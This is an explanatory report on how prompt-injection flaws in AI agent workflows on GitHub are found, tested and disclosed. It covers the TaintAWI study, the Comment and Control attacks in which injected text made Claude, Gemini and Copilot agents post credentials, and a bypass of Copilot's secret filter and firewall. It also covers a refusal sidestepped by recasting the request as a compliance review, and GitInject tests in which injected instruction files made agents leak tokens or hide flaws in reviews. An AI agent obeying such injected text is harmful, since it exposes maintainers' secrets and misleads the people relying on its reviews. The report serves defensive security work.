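# Coordinated disclosure of flaws in AI agent prompts and workflow configurations

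## How an AI agent is configured and how a flaw in the configuration is reported

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or posting comments. The person who sets up the agent writes its instructions (the prompt), decides which event starts it, and chooses its tools and permissions. A configuration flaw is a poor choice in this setup that can let an outsider steer the agent, even when its code and model work as intended. The usual way to exploit such a flaw is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in an outsider's text that it should treat only as data.

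Researchers and companies usually handle flaws in ordinary software through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, the people responsible get time to fix it, and the details become public afterwards. This practice developed for products that have a supplier and version numbers. A configuration flaw may be just three lines in one project's settings file, and then it is much less obvious who should fix it, whom to warn, or whether it counts as a vulnerability. Most of the documented cases come from GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, and in particular from GitHub Actions, its system for automating routine tasks.

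### A workflow file and what is in it

A workflow file is a text file that sets out what GitHub Actions should run, when, and with which permissions. By the definition in GitHub's *Workflows*, a workflow consists of one or more jobs, and an event in the repository, a schedule or a person can start it. The file sits in the repository itself, in a folder named .github/workflows, so in a public project anyone can read it. One of GitHub's own examples of a use for workflows is labelling new issues. (An issue is a post in which a user reports a bug or asks for a feature.)

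Traditionally, workflows ran fixed commands. Maintainers, the people who run a repository, can now have a workflow call an AI agent, which makes it an agentic workflow. They usually do this through an action, a reusable component that a vendor publishes and many workflow files call. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) found one such action, Anthropic's claude-code-action, in 5,212 workflow files. The agent's operator is whoever configures and runs it, which in open source is usually the maintainer.

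Their worked example comes from OpenAI's public repository for Codex, the company's coding agent. The workflow sorts incoming issues by attaching labels to them. In plain words it comes to this:

```
START   when someone opens an issue

JOB 1   call codex-action
        who may set it off:  anyone
        token:               may read the repository
        prompt:              "pick labels for this issue"
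                             + the issue's title and text
        result:              a list of labels

JOB 2   run a short script
        token:               may also change issues
        for every label in the list, add it to the issue
```

In the full file, OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, the workflow starts when someone opens an issue, which any GitHub user can do on a public repository, or when a special label is attached to an existing issue. A workflow normally also has a guard, a setting that stops outsiders from triggering or steering the agent. According to OpenAI's guide to the action, *Codex GitHub Action*, only users with write access to the repository can run it by default. The labeller turns this guard off by setting the list of allowed users to "*", which means everybody. This is understandable because most people who report bugs have no write access, and a labeller that skipped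 their issues would be of little use.

In the prompt, OpenAI asks the model to choose one label for the type of issue, one for the product if the issue concerns a particular product, and any that apply from a list of fifteen narrower topics. GitHub Actions inserts the issue's number, title and text at the bottom. The model therefore receives one continuous document, written partly by OpenAI and partly by whoever opened the issue.

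Codex can run commands and read the repository while it works. It also has a token, the credential a job uses to act on the repository, which OpenAI has limited here to reading. The action also needs a secret key to reach OpenAI's models. To protect the key, the action by default gives up administrator rights on the machine before Codex starts, and the labeller keeps that default. When Codex finishes, its last message passes to the second job. A script there checks that the message contains a list and adds each entry to the issue as a label, using a token that can write to issues.

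### Two ways to steer it

Wang and colleagues distinguish two patterns, and the labeller has both. In the prompt-to-agent pattern, an outsider writes text in the issue, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction and carries it out with its own tools. The possible harm depends on those tools and on the token's permissions. The labeller's token is read-only, so the agent cannot change the repository directly.

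It is debatable whether this should count as a vulnerability. In *PromptPwnd*, an earlier description of the same kind of flaw for the security company Aikido, Daelman wrote that a Codex workflow is vulnerable only if the operator has both opened it to everyone and weakened the protection of administrator rights. OpenAI did only the former. Wang and colleagues use a broader test, under which a workflow is vulnerable if an outsider can make the agent use the capabilities it has. OpenAI's file is vulnerable under this test but not under Daelman's, which makes it harder for a maintainer to decide what to do with a report about it.

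In the prompt-to-script pattern, an outsider only has to influence the agent's answer, not make the agent misuse a tool, because a later script acts on that answer with permissions the agent never had. OpenAI's split into two jobs is a sensible precaution because it keeps write access away from the model, but the second job still receives the model's answer. OpenAI also requires the answer to be a list of text strings but doesn't specify which strings are allowed, so an incorrect label produced under an outsider's influence also passes the check.

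An attacker can do little damage through this workflow. The issue number comes from GitHub's record of the event, not from the model, so an outsider can get wrong labels only onto the issue that triggered the run. The script also treats each label as plain data, never as a command. Other workflows lacked such protections. In an example Google published for its action run-gemini-cli, the model's answer also determined which issue to relabel, so a malicious issue could change the labels on another. In a template GitHub offered for summarising issues, the script inserted the model's answer into a command line, where part of it could run as a command. Google and GitHub have since changed these files.

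It is hard to identify any single line of the labeller as a bug. The setting that admits everybody is an option that works as OpenAI documents. The labeller has to read the issue, and the model is meant to follow instructions in a prompt. The agent's token is narrower than it might have been, and the script checks its input. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that an action's prompt input, set of tools or reusable output is not a vulnerability by itself, but becomes dangerous when a workflow combines it with text from outsiders. They exclude flaws in an action's own code from their study. The distinction between configuration flaws and ordinary code bugs is not always clear, though. GitHub's summary template put untrusted text in a command line, which any programmer would recognise as a mistake, and the only novelty was that the text came from a model.

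### Four places for a repair

A repair could go into the model, the action, the workflow file or the platform, meaning the service on which the workflow runs. For the issue labeller the options look roughly like this:

| Place | Who controls it | What a repair could be |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that trains it (OpenAI) | Train the model to disregard instructions inside issue text |
| Action | The vendor that publishes it (OpenAI) | Drop the "everybody" option, or take trusted instructions and outside text through separate inputs |
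| Workflow file | The repository's maintainers (OpenAI) | Restrict who can trigger the agent, or accept only labels from a fixed list |
| Platform | GitHub | Hold back agent runs that outsiders set off until a maintainer approves them |

OpenAI appears three times only because it was using its own agent on its own repository. In a typical project, the workflow file is the only item in the table that the maintainers control.

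Protection in each place has limits. Training makes a model harder to fool but doesn't make it safe. In its security advice for Claude Code, Anthropic lists protections but adds that "no system is completely immune to all attacks". As an easy substitute, maintainers sometimes tell the model in the prompt to ignore injection attempts. Wang and colleagues don't count this as a guard because the same model reads both the warning and the attack.

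A change to the action can reach many projects without their maintainers doing anything, provided that their workflow files use the newest release, as the one for OpenAI's labeller does. Other maintainers pin the action to one exact version, which GitHub recommends in case an attacker takes over a vendor's action. Their projects keep the old behaviour until they edit the file, so this precaution also delays the repair.

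Editing the workflow file is the most direct remedy, but the sources disagree about what to change. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text through a restricted command. Daelman tested Claude Code workflows that were open to everyone and reports that leaking a privileged token was almost always possible, even when Claude fetched the text itself. This suggests that removing the outsider's text from the prompt does not help much if the agent still reads it while holding a privileged token. Restoring the guard or reducing the token's privileges looks safer.

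GitHub, as the platform, decides which events can start a workflow and what a job's token may do if the maintainer specifies nothing. It currently leaves much to maintainers, recommending that they set the default token to read-only and raise permissions for individual jobs. GitHub is also a vendor, because it publishes ai-inference, an action that sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer.

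### The TaintAWI study

The labeller is one of several hundred cases that Wang and colleagues found with TaintAWI, an analysis program they wrote. AWI stands for "agentic workflow injection", their name for this class of flaw. They began with 1,033 AI-related actions and identified which inputs to each action reach a prompt, which outputs contain text from the model, and which settings restrict who can trigger the action. A language model did most of this classification. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 actions and agreed with the model on 95.9% of the entries. They reviewed the most widely used actions entirely by hand.

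They then gathered 13,392 workflow files, from 10,792 repositories, that call these actions. Without running the workflows, TaintAWI traces how an outsider's text can move from an issue or comment into a prompt, from the prompt into the model's answer, and from the answer into a command. It discards any route that a working guard blocks. This left 519 alerts. The researchers checked each one by hand, rejected 23 as false alarms and confirmed 496 as exploitable, about one for every 27 workflows.

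A workflow is "exploitable" here if its configuration gives an outside user or a contributor with few rights a route to attack it. Such an attacker can open issues, propose changes and post comments, but cannot touch workflow files, settings or secrets. Manual review confirmed the 496 workflows under those assumptions. TaintAWI treats a model's answer as compromised whenever outside text has reached the prompt, whether or not a given model would obey that text. The paper acknowledges that some routes may be hard to use in practice, for instance because a needed secret is missing or the workflow fails when it runs. The count of 496 therefore doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed against a current model.

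TaintAWI also misses some real flaws. In a sample of 400 alerts raised by four other scanners but not by TaintAWI, 13 were real flaws.

In most of the 496 confirmed cases, a model's answer goes unchecked into a script. Of the 496, 419 follow the prompt-to-script pattern and 103 the prompt-to-agent pattern, with 26 in both groups. GitHub's ai-inference, which the study classifies as a plain model call and not as an agent, is involved in 393. To the researchers' knowledge, 343 of the flaws had not been reported before. By the time the paper was written, maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the flaws disclosed to them.

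### The steps of coordinated disclosure

*Understanding CVD*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), is the standard account of the process. CERT/CC has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. The account divides the work among a finder, a reporter, a vendor who prepares the fix, a deployer who installs it, and sometimes a coordinator who mediates. One party can fill several of these roles. When the flaw is in a workflow file, the maintainer is both vendor and deployer, because they wrote the file and run it.

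Coordinated disclosure starts with a private report, so the finder needs a private way to reach a maintainer. The GitHub form described in *Privately reporting a security vulnerability* requires only a title and a description. If a repository has neither this form nor a published security contact, GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* recommends opening a public issue that asks for a contact without revealing anything about the flaw.

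The next step is an embargo, an agreed period of silence about the flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) describe it as time in which the "Supplier" develops a fix or mitigation, so this step involves a supplier. An embargo protects less than usual in these cases because the faulty file is public and anyone can run Aikido's free detection rules on it. GitHub considers it acceptable for the finder to publish if the maintainer never answers or asks for too long a delay.

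When a maintainer fixes a flaw in a workflow file by editing the live copy, users don't have to install a new version as they would with packaged software. However, other projects that copied the file need the same edit, and no update mechanism delivers it to them.

Version numbers matter most in the advisory, the public notice that explains what is affected and how to fix it. GitHub's advisory form has fields for the package name, the affected versions and the patched versions. GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about whether the affected versions are required. *Publishing a repository security advisory* requires information about them before publication, while *Best practices for writing repository security advisories* treats it as optional for a repository's own advisory and required only for a reviewed entry in GitHub's central database. A workflow file has no package name and normally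 no version number. A maintainer could use the version number of the software in the same repository, but that software may not be flawed.

GitHub uses these fields to identify projects that depend on the affected package and, according to its *Repository security advisories*, may send those projects automatic warnings. This can work for a flaw in an action, although GitHub doesn't warn projects that have pinned the action to an exact commit. If the flaw is in one project's workflow file, GitHub has no dependent packages to look up.

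Many advisories also carry a CVE ID, the standard public identifier for a single vulnerability. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation with authority over a stated range of products or research, can assign one. GitHub is a CNA and usually reviews a maintainer's request within 72 hours. The CVE Program explicitly assumes that the flaw is in a product, because it defines a vulnerability as a weakness "in a Product".

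Some organisations have the budget to run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a published scope. Google has such programmes, and Daelman used them to report flaws in workflows built on its Gemini agent, as did Wang and colleagues. Most small projects have no bounty programme, and GitHub advises finders not to expect payment where no public programme exists.

These mismatches stem from a distinction between a product and an instance, which is one particular installation of it. CERT/CC regards an instance set up with unsafe permissions as vulnerable but the product as sound, and it describes coordinated disclosure as the repair of products. On that reading, the issue labeller falls outside the process because codex-action is the product and OpenAI's workflow is an instance that was configured too permissively. But CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability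 Disclosure* also lists configuration decisions among the causes of vulnerabilities, and concedes that relying on the vendor for the fix may not suit some problems in AI systems. A workflow file is also an unusual instance, because its maintainer writes it and publishes it with the rest of the source code, and other projects may have copied it.

There are three main views on who should act. The first is that every confirmed flaw deserves a public advisory, so that people who rely on a project or copied its workflow can learn that they may be at risk. The second is that operators are responsible for configuration, and that a vendor has done its part once it ships safe defaults and documents the dangerous settings. The third is that contacting maintainers one by one will never keep up with the problem, so the vendor or the platform should make a single fix that covers everyone.

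## The case for a public advisory on every confirmed flaw

Researchers who want a public advisory for every confirmed flaw point out that a private report informs only the vendor. An operator who doesn't know about the flaw has no reason to remove a tool from the agent, narrow its token's permissions or search old logs for a leaked key. A vendor can reduce the danger with a silent patch, a fix released without mentioning security, but the patch protects only the operators who receive it.

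### Operators who pin their versions

Maintainers who pin an action to a specific commit (a saved state of its code) get a patch only when they edit the workflow file. Many others use a tag such as "v1", which the publisher can move to newer code at any time.

Recent attacks have given maintainers more reason to pin. *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud* (Zanki, 2026) reported in September that two hijacked actions, used by thousands of repositories, had become available on GitHub again with their malicious tags still in place. A workflow pinned to an older, clean commit would have kept running the clean code. After another series of attacks, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended pinning trusted versions of software packages and waiting before taking new ones, so that other people have time to notice a problem, according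 to TechRadar's *CISA warns that Nx Console and GitHub repositories abused*.

A silent patch therefore tends to miss careful operators who stay on a fixed version. That precaution is worthwhile only if someone tells them when their version turns out to be dangerous, which an advisory normally does. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* adds that vulnerability scanners won't flag a flaw without a CVE ID, and that a security team has nothing to track without an advisory.

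This argument has a gap, because GitHub's automatic warnings skip projects that pin dependencies to a commit. Their operators would have to read the advisory themselves or use another scanner that can match commits to versions. Both options still require a published advisory.

### Comment and Control

The fullest example is Comment and Control, an attack that the security engineer Aonan Guan published on 15 April 2026. He found it in one vendor's agent, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try it on other agents. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his post. In each case, an outsider's text on GitHub led the agent to reveal credentials through GitHub itself, so the attacker needed no server.

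Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that checks pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) for security problems. The action put the pull request's title straight into the prompt and placed no limits on the agent's tools. When Guan wrote instructions into a title, Claude carried them out and posted the result as a "security finding" in a comment that included the project's Anthropic key and GitHub token.

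Maintainers use Google's Gemini CLI Action to handle issues. A misleading issue title and a few follow-up comments caused Gemini to post its own API key, which gives access to Google's models, in a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot Agent was harder to attack. It starts work when a maintainer assigns it an issue, so Guan hid his instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display. A maintainer would have seen only a harmless request. GitHub had also protected the agent with a filter that keeps secrets away from its commands, a scanner that looks for credentials in its output, and a firewall. Guan bypassed all three, and Copilot put four credentials, in disguised form, in a new pull request.

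Black & White Path's *Prompt Injection Threat*, a summary of Guan's post, gives the dates of the reports and payments:

| Agent | Reported | Paid | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | 17 October 2025 | $100 on 25 November 2025 | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | 29 October 2025 | $1,337 on 20 January 2026 | Added warnings to the agent's built-in instructions |
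| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | 8 February 2026 | $500 on 4 March 2026 | Called the exposure a known limitation of the design and said it was exploring further restrictions |

Anthropic first rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, where 9.0 or higher is "critical". It asked Guan whether the method could also steal GitHub tokens, confirmed that it could, and raised the rating to 9.4. The $100 bounty seems low for that rating, although bounties depend on a programme's scope as well as on severity. Anthropic also told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

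GitHub at first closed the Copilot report, saying it knew of the issue and could not reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's own code that GitHub had built a filter to stop this kind of leak, and GitHub reopened the report. Black & White Path states that GitHub deployed a fix on 4 March, but the reply Guan quotes mentions only work in progress.

None of the three vendors had published an advisory or assigned a CVE ID when Guan's post appeared, according to The Next Web. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, an article from later that month, reported that they still had not. By then, Anthropic's fix was more than 140 days old. An operator who had pinned the action in early autumn 2025 would have run the vulnerable version the whole time, with only a public commit and some new advice in the documentation as warning.

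The rating of 9.4 probably overstates the risk to a typical project. Guan notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, the personal copies in which outsiders usually prepare their changes. A stranger can therefore use the attack on Anthropic's action to get a project's secrets only where a maintainer has chosen a more permissive trigger. An advisory with one sentence naming that trigger would have let most operators rule themselves out in a minute and let the others know they needed to act.

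Updating would not have been enough for those others anyway. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google's new warnings left Gemini with the same tools as before. He also said the attack on Anthropic's action would still work in principle with different wording, though he had not attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's fix. If he is right, operators needed to know that the agent had more tools than its job required, which they could not learn from a patch.

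Comment and Control is also an easy case for advocates of public advisories. The careless prompt and the missing tool limits were in Anthropic's own action, and GitHub built all of Copilot's protections. Both are products, so an advisory could have named them. It is much less clear what an advisory should look like for a labelling workflow that exists in one repository.

Vendors don't always publish an advisory, even when the flaw is in ordinary code. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Guan later accused Anthropic of silently patching a hole in Claude Code's network sandbox, which limits the servers the agent can contact. Anthropic answered that it had found and fixed the hole before his report arrived. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, the fix appeared in a public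 commit on 27 March 2026 and in a release four days later, with no CVE ID and no mention in the release notes. Anyone watching the code for security fixes could have spotted it before users had a version to install. A different sandbox flaw in Claude Code did get a public entry that April, GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), so the novelty of AI agents can't fully explain the lack of one here.

### PromptPwnd and what counts as confirmed

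The danger of the general pattern was already known when Aikido named it PromptPwnd in December 2025. Trail of Bits, in *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025), had shown in August how an issue could trick Copilot into adding a backdoor to a project, and Guan's first report had reached Anthropic in October. Daelman nonetheless presented PromptPwnd as a new class of vulnerability that Aikido was the first to identify and disclose.

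Daelman named Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's AI Inference as affected products. Critics object that he demonstrated the attack on only one of the four, which his post confirms.

The demonstration used Google's own Gemini CLI repository, where an agent sorted incoming issues. Daelman made a private copy, gave it test credentials and submitted an issue with hidden instructions. The agent rewrote the issue so that its text contained the Gemini key and the GitHub token. This is good evidence because he used the real workflow and followed the attack through to the leak. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

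The post gives much less detail about the other three. Daelman mentions tests of Claude Code but describes no steps. He lists the two settings that an operator would have to get wrong in Codex, and names an option in AI Inference that would put privileged tokens within an attacker's reach. He also writes that the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies but does not name them, so nobody outside Aikido can check the figure.

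Daelman gave no steps to reproduce the flaw he warned about in Claude Code, but Microsoft (2026) has since backed up part of his warning. Its researchers built a test workflow that outsiders could trigger, the setting Daelman had called extremely dangerous, and got the agent to read out the workflow's Anthropic key. Daelman had claimed that a GitHub token leaked, so the result isn't quite the same, but it makes his account more believable than it was in December.

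The dispute matters here because the researchers' demand covers "confirmed" flaws, and people use that word for very different amounts of evidence. An attack can do harm only if an outsider can start the workflow, the outsider's text reaches the model, and the model obeys it. The agent also needs access to something valuable and a way to send it out or misuse it. A person can check some of these conditions by reading the workflow file, but somebody has to run the workflow to find out whether the model obeys and whether a sandbox or firewall then blocks the attack.

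Testing a suspected flaw in a real workflow no longer takes much effort. *GitInject*, a 2026 research project, provides an open-source tool that creates temporary repositories and starts real GitHub workflows in them, whereas earlier tests of agents only simulated the tools. It is therefore reasonable to ask for one successful run from start to finish before an advisory goes out, and for the exact version, model, trigger and permissions.

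A private report should require less evidence than a public advisory. If a maintainer's file appears to let strangers steer an agent, it is worth telling the maintainer even if nobody has tested the attack, since the maintainer is best placed to know whether the workflow still runs and what its secrets give access to. Daelman's Gemini finding and all of Guan's findings would meet the standard for an advisory. Daelman's claims about Codex and AI Inference would not, at least yet, and neither would most of the 496 flaws that Wang and colleagues confirmed by reading files, although each of those flaws would justify a message to the maintainer. Issuing an advisory for every confirmed flaw would therefore produce far fewer advisories than the large counts suggest.

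It would be a mistake to also require that an attack work reliably, or against the newest model. Microsoft's researchers expected Claude to refuse to print a credential, and got around this by presenting the request as a compliance review and asking for the key in altered form. An attacker can keep rewording a request in the same way, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that the next one will fail.

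### What attackers have tried

Microsoft began its research after it saw prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors. It doesn't say how many. In one case, someone had opened an issue on a fork of a large documentation project, where a bot could search and read files and propose changes. The issue looked like a request for a diagnostic feature. The bot followed it and prepared a change to a documentation page. If anyone had accepted the change, it would have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes that the person was using the fork as a practice target to find out which wordings work.

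The hackerbot-claw campaign targeted working projects in late February and early March 2026. Datadog, a monitoring company that found malicious issues and pull requests in two of its own repositories, describes the attacker as an AI agent designed to target GitHub Actions and workflows that use language models. Most of its known successes had little to do with fooling a model. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* lists the techniques used against five repositories. Only one of the techniques was prompt injection, and it did not yield a token. The one confirmed token theft on the list resulted from a conventional mistake: a privileged workflow ran code from an outsider's pull request.

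A larger figure circulated in November 2026, when rulestack (2026) wrote on the programmers' site DEV about 83 hidden commands aimed at 61 repositories. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, traces the number to a 29 October report in The Register on findings by the security company Radware. The attack happened on 1 September, when someone used 74 accounts to post 77 malicious issues, pull requests and comments within 43 minutes and six more in the next two minutes. Many of the accounts had normal histories as developers, and Radware thinks their owners had probably lost control of them.

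The hidden text in this campaign consisted of commands for the shell, the program that executes typed commands. As Owen points out, it did not address an AI model, though the campaign is easy to mistake for prompt injection, partly because Radware came across it while studying prompt injection. The attack worked only where a workflow pasted an outsider's words directly into a script. Radware found evidence in two cases that the command had run, but could not establish whether the attacker had gained write access or changed any code.

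The 83 posts show that outsiders test public workflows for configuration mistakes in bulk and very quickly, although they don't measure attacks on AI agents. The same method could be aimed at agents with little effort. There is less evidence of actual harm. Apart from the compromise of the coding tool Cline, which began with an AI agent that sorted issues, the publicly known cases are mostly attempts.

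### Whether an advisory helps attackers

If operators have no fix to install, publishing an advisory may teach attackers about the flaw before anyone can close it. The September campaign makes this worry more serious, because a maintainer who reads advisories once a week can't keep up with someone who posts to dozens of projects within the hour.

The researchers' first answer is that secrecy hides little when the workflow file is already public. This is true, but it doesn't settle the question, because an advisory that names a vulnerable file still saves a lot of time for an attacker who could in theory read every workflow file on GitHub.

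Their better answer is that operators can usually protect themselves without waiting for a vendor. Guan recommends giving an agent only the tools and secrets that its task requires. Microsoft suggests that no workflow should let an agent process outsiders' text, reach secrets, and either change things or communicate externally, all at once. An operator can remove any one of these abilities by editing the workflow file, so an advisory published before a patch can still include steps for operators to take.

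Operators might also never hear about some flaws if researchers had to stay silent until vendors fixed them completely. An embargo makes sense when a vendor is working towards a repair that will end the problem. Vendors can make prompt injection harder, but Guan argues that it isn't a bug in the usual sense, because an agent that reviews pull requests has to read what strangers write in them. GitHub described the Copilot leak as an "architectural limitation".

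Researchers can also publish only part of what they find. Daelman released the general pattern and Aikido's detection rules but withheld details of affected workflows that their owners had not yet fixed. Attackers who use the rules still have to search for vulnerable workflows. During the hackerbot-claw campaign, a notice dated 1 March 2026 on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) warned maintainers about the kinds of workflow under attack, such as those that run code from outsiders' pull requests or never check who triggered them. Such a warning doesn't need a package name or version number, so it is a useful model for flaws that recur across many separate workflow files.

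Microsoft's handling of the Claude Code flaw shows that a short delay before publication can work when there is a product to fix. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic released a fix on 5 May. A month later, Microsoft published an account that gave the fixed version number, the conditions under which the attack had worked and the steps operators should take. Operators who had pinned a version could compare it with the fixed one to see whether they needed to update.

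How long to wait before publishing an advisory should depend on who benefits from it. When a flaw affects only one project's workflow, an advisory that names the project before the Workflow is fixed mostly helps attackers, because few other people can act on it. After the fix, it can warn anyone who copied the file and alert the project's users that releases from the vulnerable period should be checked. When the flaw is in an action that thousands of projects call, the balance favours publishing as soon as the vendor's fix is public, because attackers can then read the change and operators who have pinned an older version don't know they need it.

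## The case that configuration is the operator's responsibility

An advisory has to identify what is at fault. When a researcher shows that an outsider can steer an agent, the vendor often replies that the agent works as designed and that the fault lies with whoever set it up, for letting it read the wrong text or giving it too much power.

A reasonable argument supports this reply. An agent that reads text and runs commands is a general tool. Five colleagues who share a private repository may be right to let it run commands on each other's pull requests, while the same settings on a public repository could give a stranger the project's keys. The vendor ships the same product to both groups and can't tell them apart, but the operator knows who can send text to the agent and whether the task needs write access. On this view, a report about a documented but dangerous setting should go to the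 person who chose it.

### Vendors in their own words

Anthropic gives the plainest warning of this kind in *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, the instructions for the action that Guan attacked first in Comment and Control. Anthropic says the action "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is intended only for "trusted PRs" (pull requests). It recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve every outside contributor's workflow run before it starts.

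A maintainer can act on this warning because it describes the attack, the safe use and the setting that enforces that use. But following the warning rules out much of what people want from an automatic security review. Reviewing colleagues' code is worthwhile because they make mistakes too, but a deliberate backdoor is more likely to come from a stranger.

Vendors had already taken this position on coding assistants. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, described an attack through rules files, which set out a project's conventions for an assistant. He and his colleagues at Pillar Security hid instructions in one using characters that a model can read but people can't see. When they asked the code editor Cursor for a simple web page, it added a script from an attacker's site without mentioning it in its reply.

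According to Karliner, Cursor decided on 6 March 2025 that users were responsible for the risk. Pillar sent more evidence, and Cursor answered on 8 March that the issue was not a vulnerability on its side. GitHub received the report on 12 March and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

GitHub's answer works only if users can see what they are approving, and Karliner found that GitHub's own page for reviewing pull requests didn't show the hidden characters either. On 1 May, GitHub began to warn users when a file contains hidden text. This seems a sensible division of labour, since users still have to read the file but GitHub alerts them to text they can't see. The answer is much weaker for agentic workflows, where the agent often acts before anybody reviews what it proposes.

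Anthropic took a similar position in 2026 on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard it created for connecting AI agents to tools. In one of MCP's modes, an application starts a tool as a program on the same computer, using a command from its configuration. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that some developers had let users fill in that command, so outsiders could run any command on those developers' servers. OX ran commands this way on six live platforms. Anthropic's MCP libraries run whatever command they receive, even one that doesn't start a tool.

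Anthropic called this behaviour "expected" and declined to change it. According to OX's summary of the reply, MCP's way of starting tools is a secure default, and developers are responsible for checking the input. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* similarly warns that this mode "is not a sandbox", and that anyone who runs a tool with reduced privileges must enforce the limit themselves. The policy still treats a report about the mode as in scope if an attacker can reach the same code through MCP's network connections or break out of a sandbox.

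Anthropic has the stronger argument in the simplest case. The function at issue exists to start programs, and OX Security's example of bad practice is an application that passes a user's text straight to it. Anthropic's refusal is harder to defend given the changes OX suggested. Anthropic could limit users to commands the developer has listed, or require developers to switch on a clearly named "dangerous mode". Neither change requires Anthropic to know who the users are.

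OX also found developers who understood the danger and still failed to contain it. Flowise, a tool for building agents, allowed only certain commands, but OX bypassed its filter in one step by using an option of a permitted command. Flowise's developers are operators to Anthropic but vendors to a company that installs Flowise. If each party passes the responsibility to the next, it can fall to someone who doesn't know there is a command to check.

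### The GitInject experiments

*GitInject* gives good evidence that an attack's success depends on the workflow's setup, which operators can change, as well as on how easily the model is fooled. The researchers tried eleven attacks on workflows built around Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline, running each attack five times per model. Their tool submitted the malicious issue, comment or pull request to a live test repository and checked for the result, such as a token in a public comment. Of 23 attack-workflow pairings, 15 succeeded against at least one model.

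Several results depended on details outside both the prompt and the model. A standard step in GitHub workflows copies the repository onto the machine that runs the job and, by default, leaves the job's token in a file there. Codex, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, followed instructions in a pull request description to read that file and post the token. Google's workflow had a one-line setting that keeps the token out of the file, so the same attack would have failed there. Simpler attempts failed because a sandbox had removed the token from the agent's environment, or because network rules blocked access to outside servers.

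GitHub's own rules also affected the outcome. In one experiment, Claude moved a release tag onto unreviewed code in all five runs when the researchers used the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started when they tried from an outsider's fork.

Tests that only simulate an agent's tools miss these details. The researchers compared three such tests with live results for 69 attack routes, 14 of which had worked. AgentDojo, the best of the three, rated 10 of those 14 as safe and predicted success for 8 of the 55 that had failed. The other two missed all 14. This supports a vendor's claim that it can't judge the danger without knowing the setup.

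The researchers then changed the workflows and repeated nine attacks that arrive by pull request, alongside five ordinary review tasks:

| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks still completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't store the token when copying the repository | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
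| All three of these changes | 2 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |

The change to token storage had no downside in these tests, so there is little reason not to make it. Limiting the agent to advice, so that it couldn't merge a pull request by itself, didn't prevent any of the nine attacks from achieving their goals, because the agent could still leak a token or write a misleading review. Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine, but it also denies the service to outsiders.

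The experiments left out workflows that wait for a maintainer's approval, the setting Anthropic recommends. *GitInject* points out that none of these attacks can succeed unless a maintainer gives approval. The setting therefore protects a project only if its maintainers read carefully before approving.

The researchers took the GitHub workflows from the vendors' published examples and changed only the event that starts Google's, so the 15 successes can't be attributed to careless operators. The attacks that worked most widely also exploited a feature the vendors designed. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI each load an instruction file from the repository and treat its contents as coming from the owner. An outsider can add such a file in a pull request, and the agent then follows it while reviewing that pull request.

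In one test, the pull request contained a security module with a subtle flaw and an instruction file that told the reviewer to leave such code to another team. Claude's review didn't mention the flaw, though Claude had reported it when the file was absent. Anthropic's *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code* advises using automated reviews alongside manual ones. Manual review would limit the harm from a misleading automated review, but it wouldn't help with a leaked token.

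Whether the attacks succeeded also depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds of attack through instruction files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Claude and GPT models in the study were vulnerable to both. Operators can choose which model to use, but only the vendor can train it to resist these attacks.

The results may overstate what a stranger could do. The researchers changed Google's trigger to get around GitHub's rule on secrets and forks. They kept the usual trigger for Claude and Codex, which also need a secret key to run, so those attacks probably require a project that has made its key available in some other way. The researchers also ran each attack only five times, and they calculate that an attack that failed every time could still have a success rate as high as 43%.

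### GitLost

The GitLost case looks at first like a simple operator error. Levi published *GitLost* for the company Noma Security on 6 July 2026, describing an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. Teams using this product write a task in ordinary language, and an agent based on Claude or Copilot carries it out.

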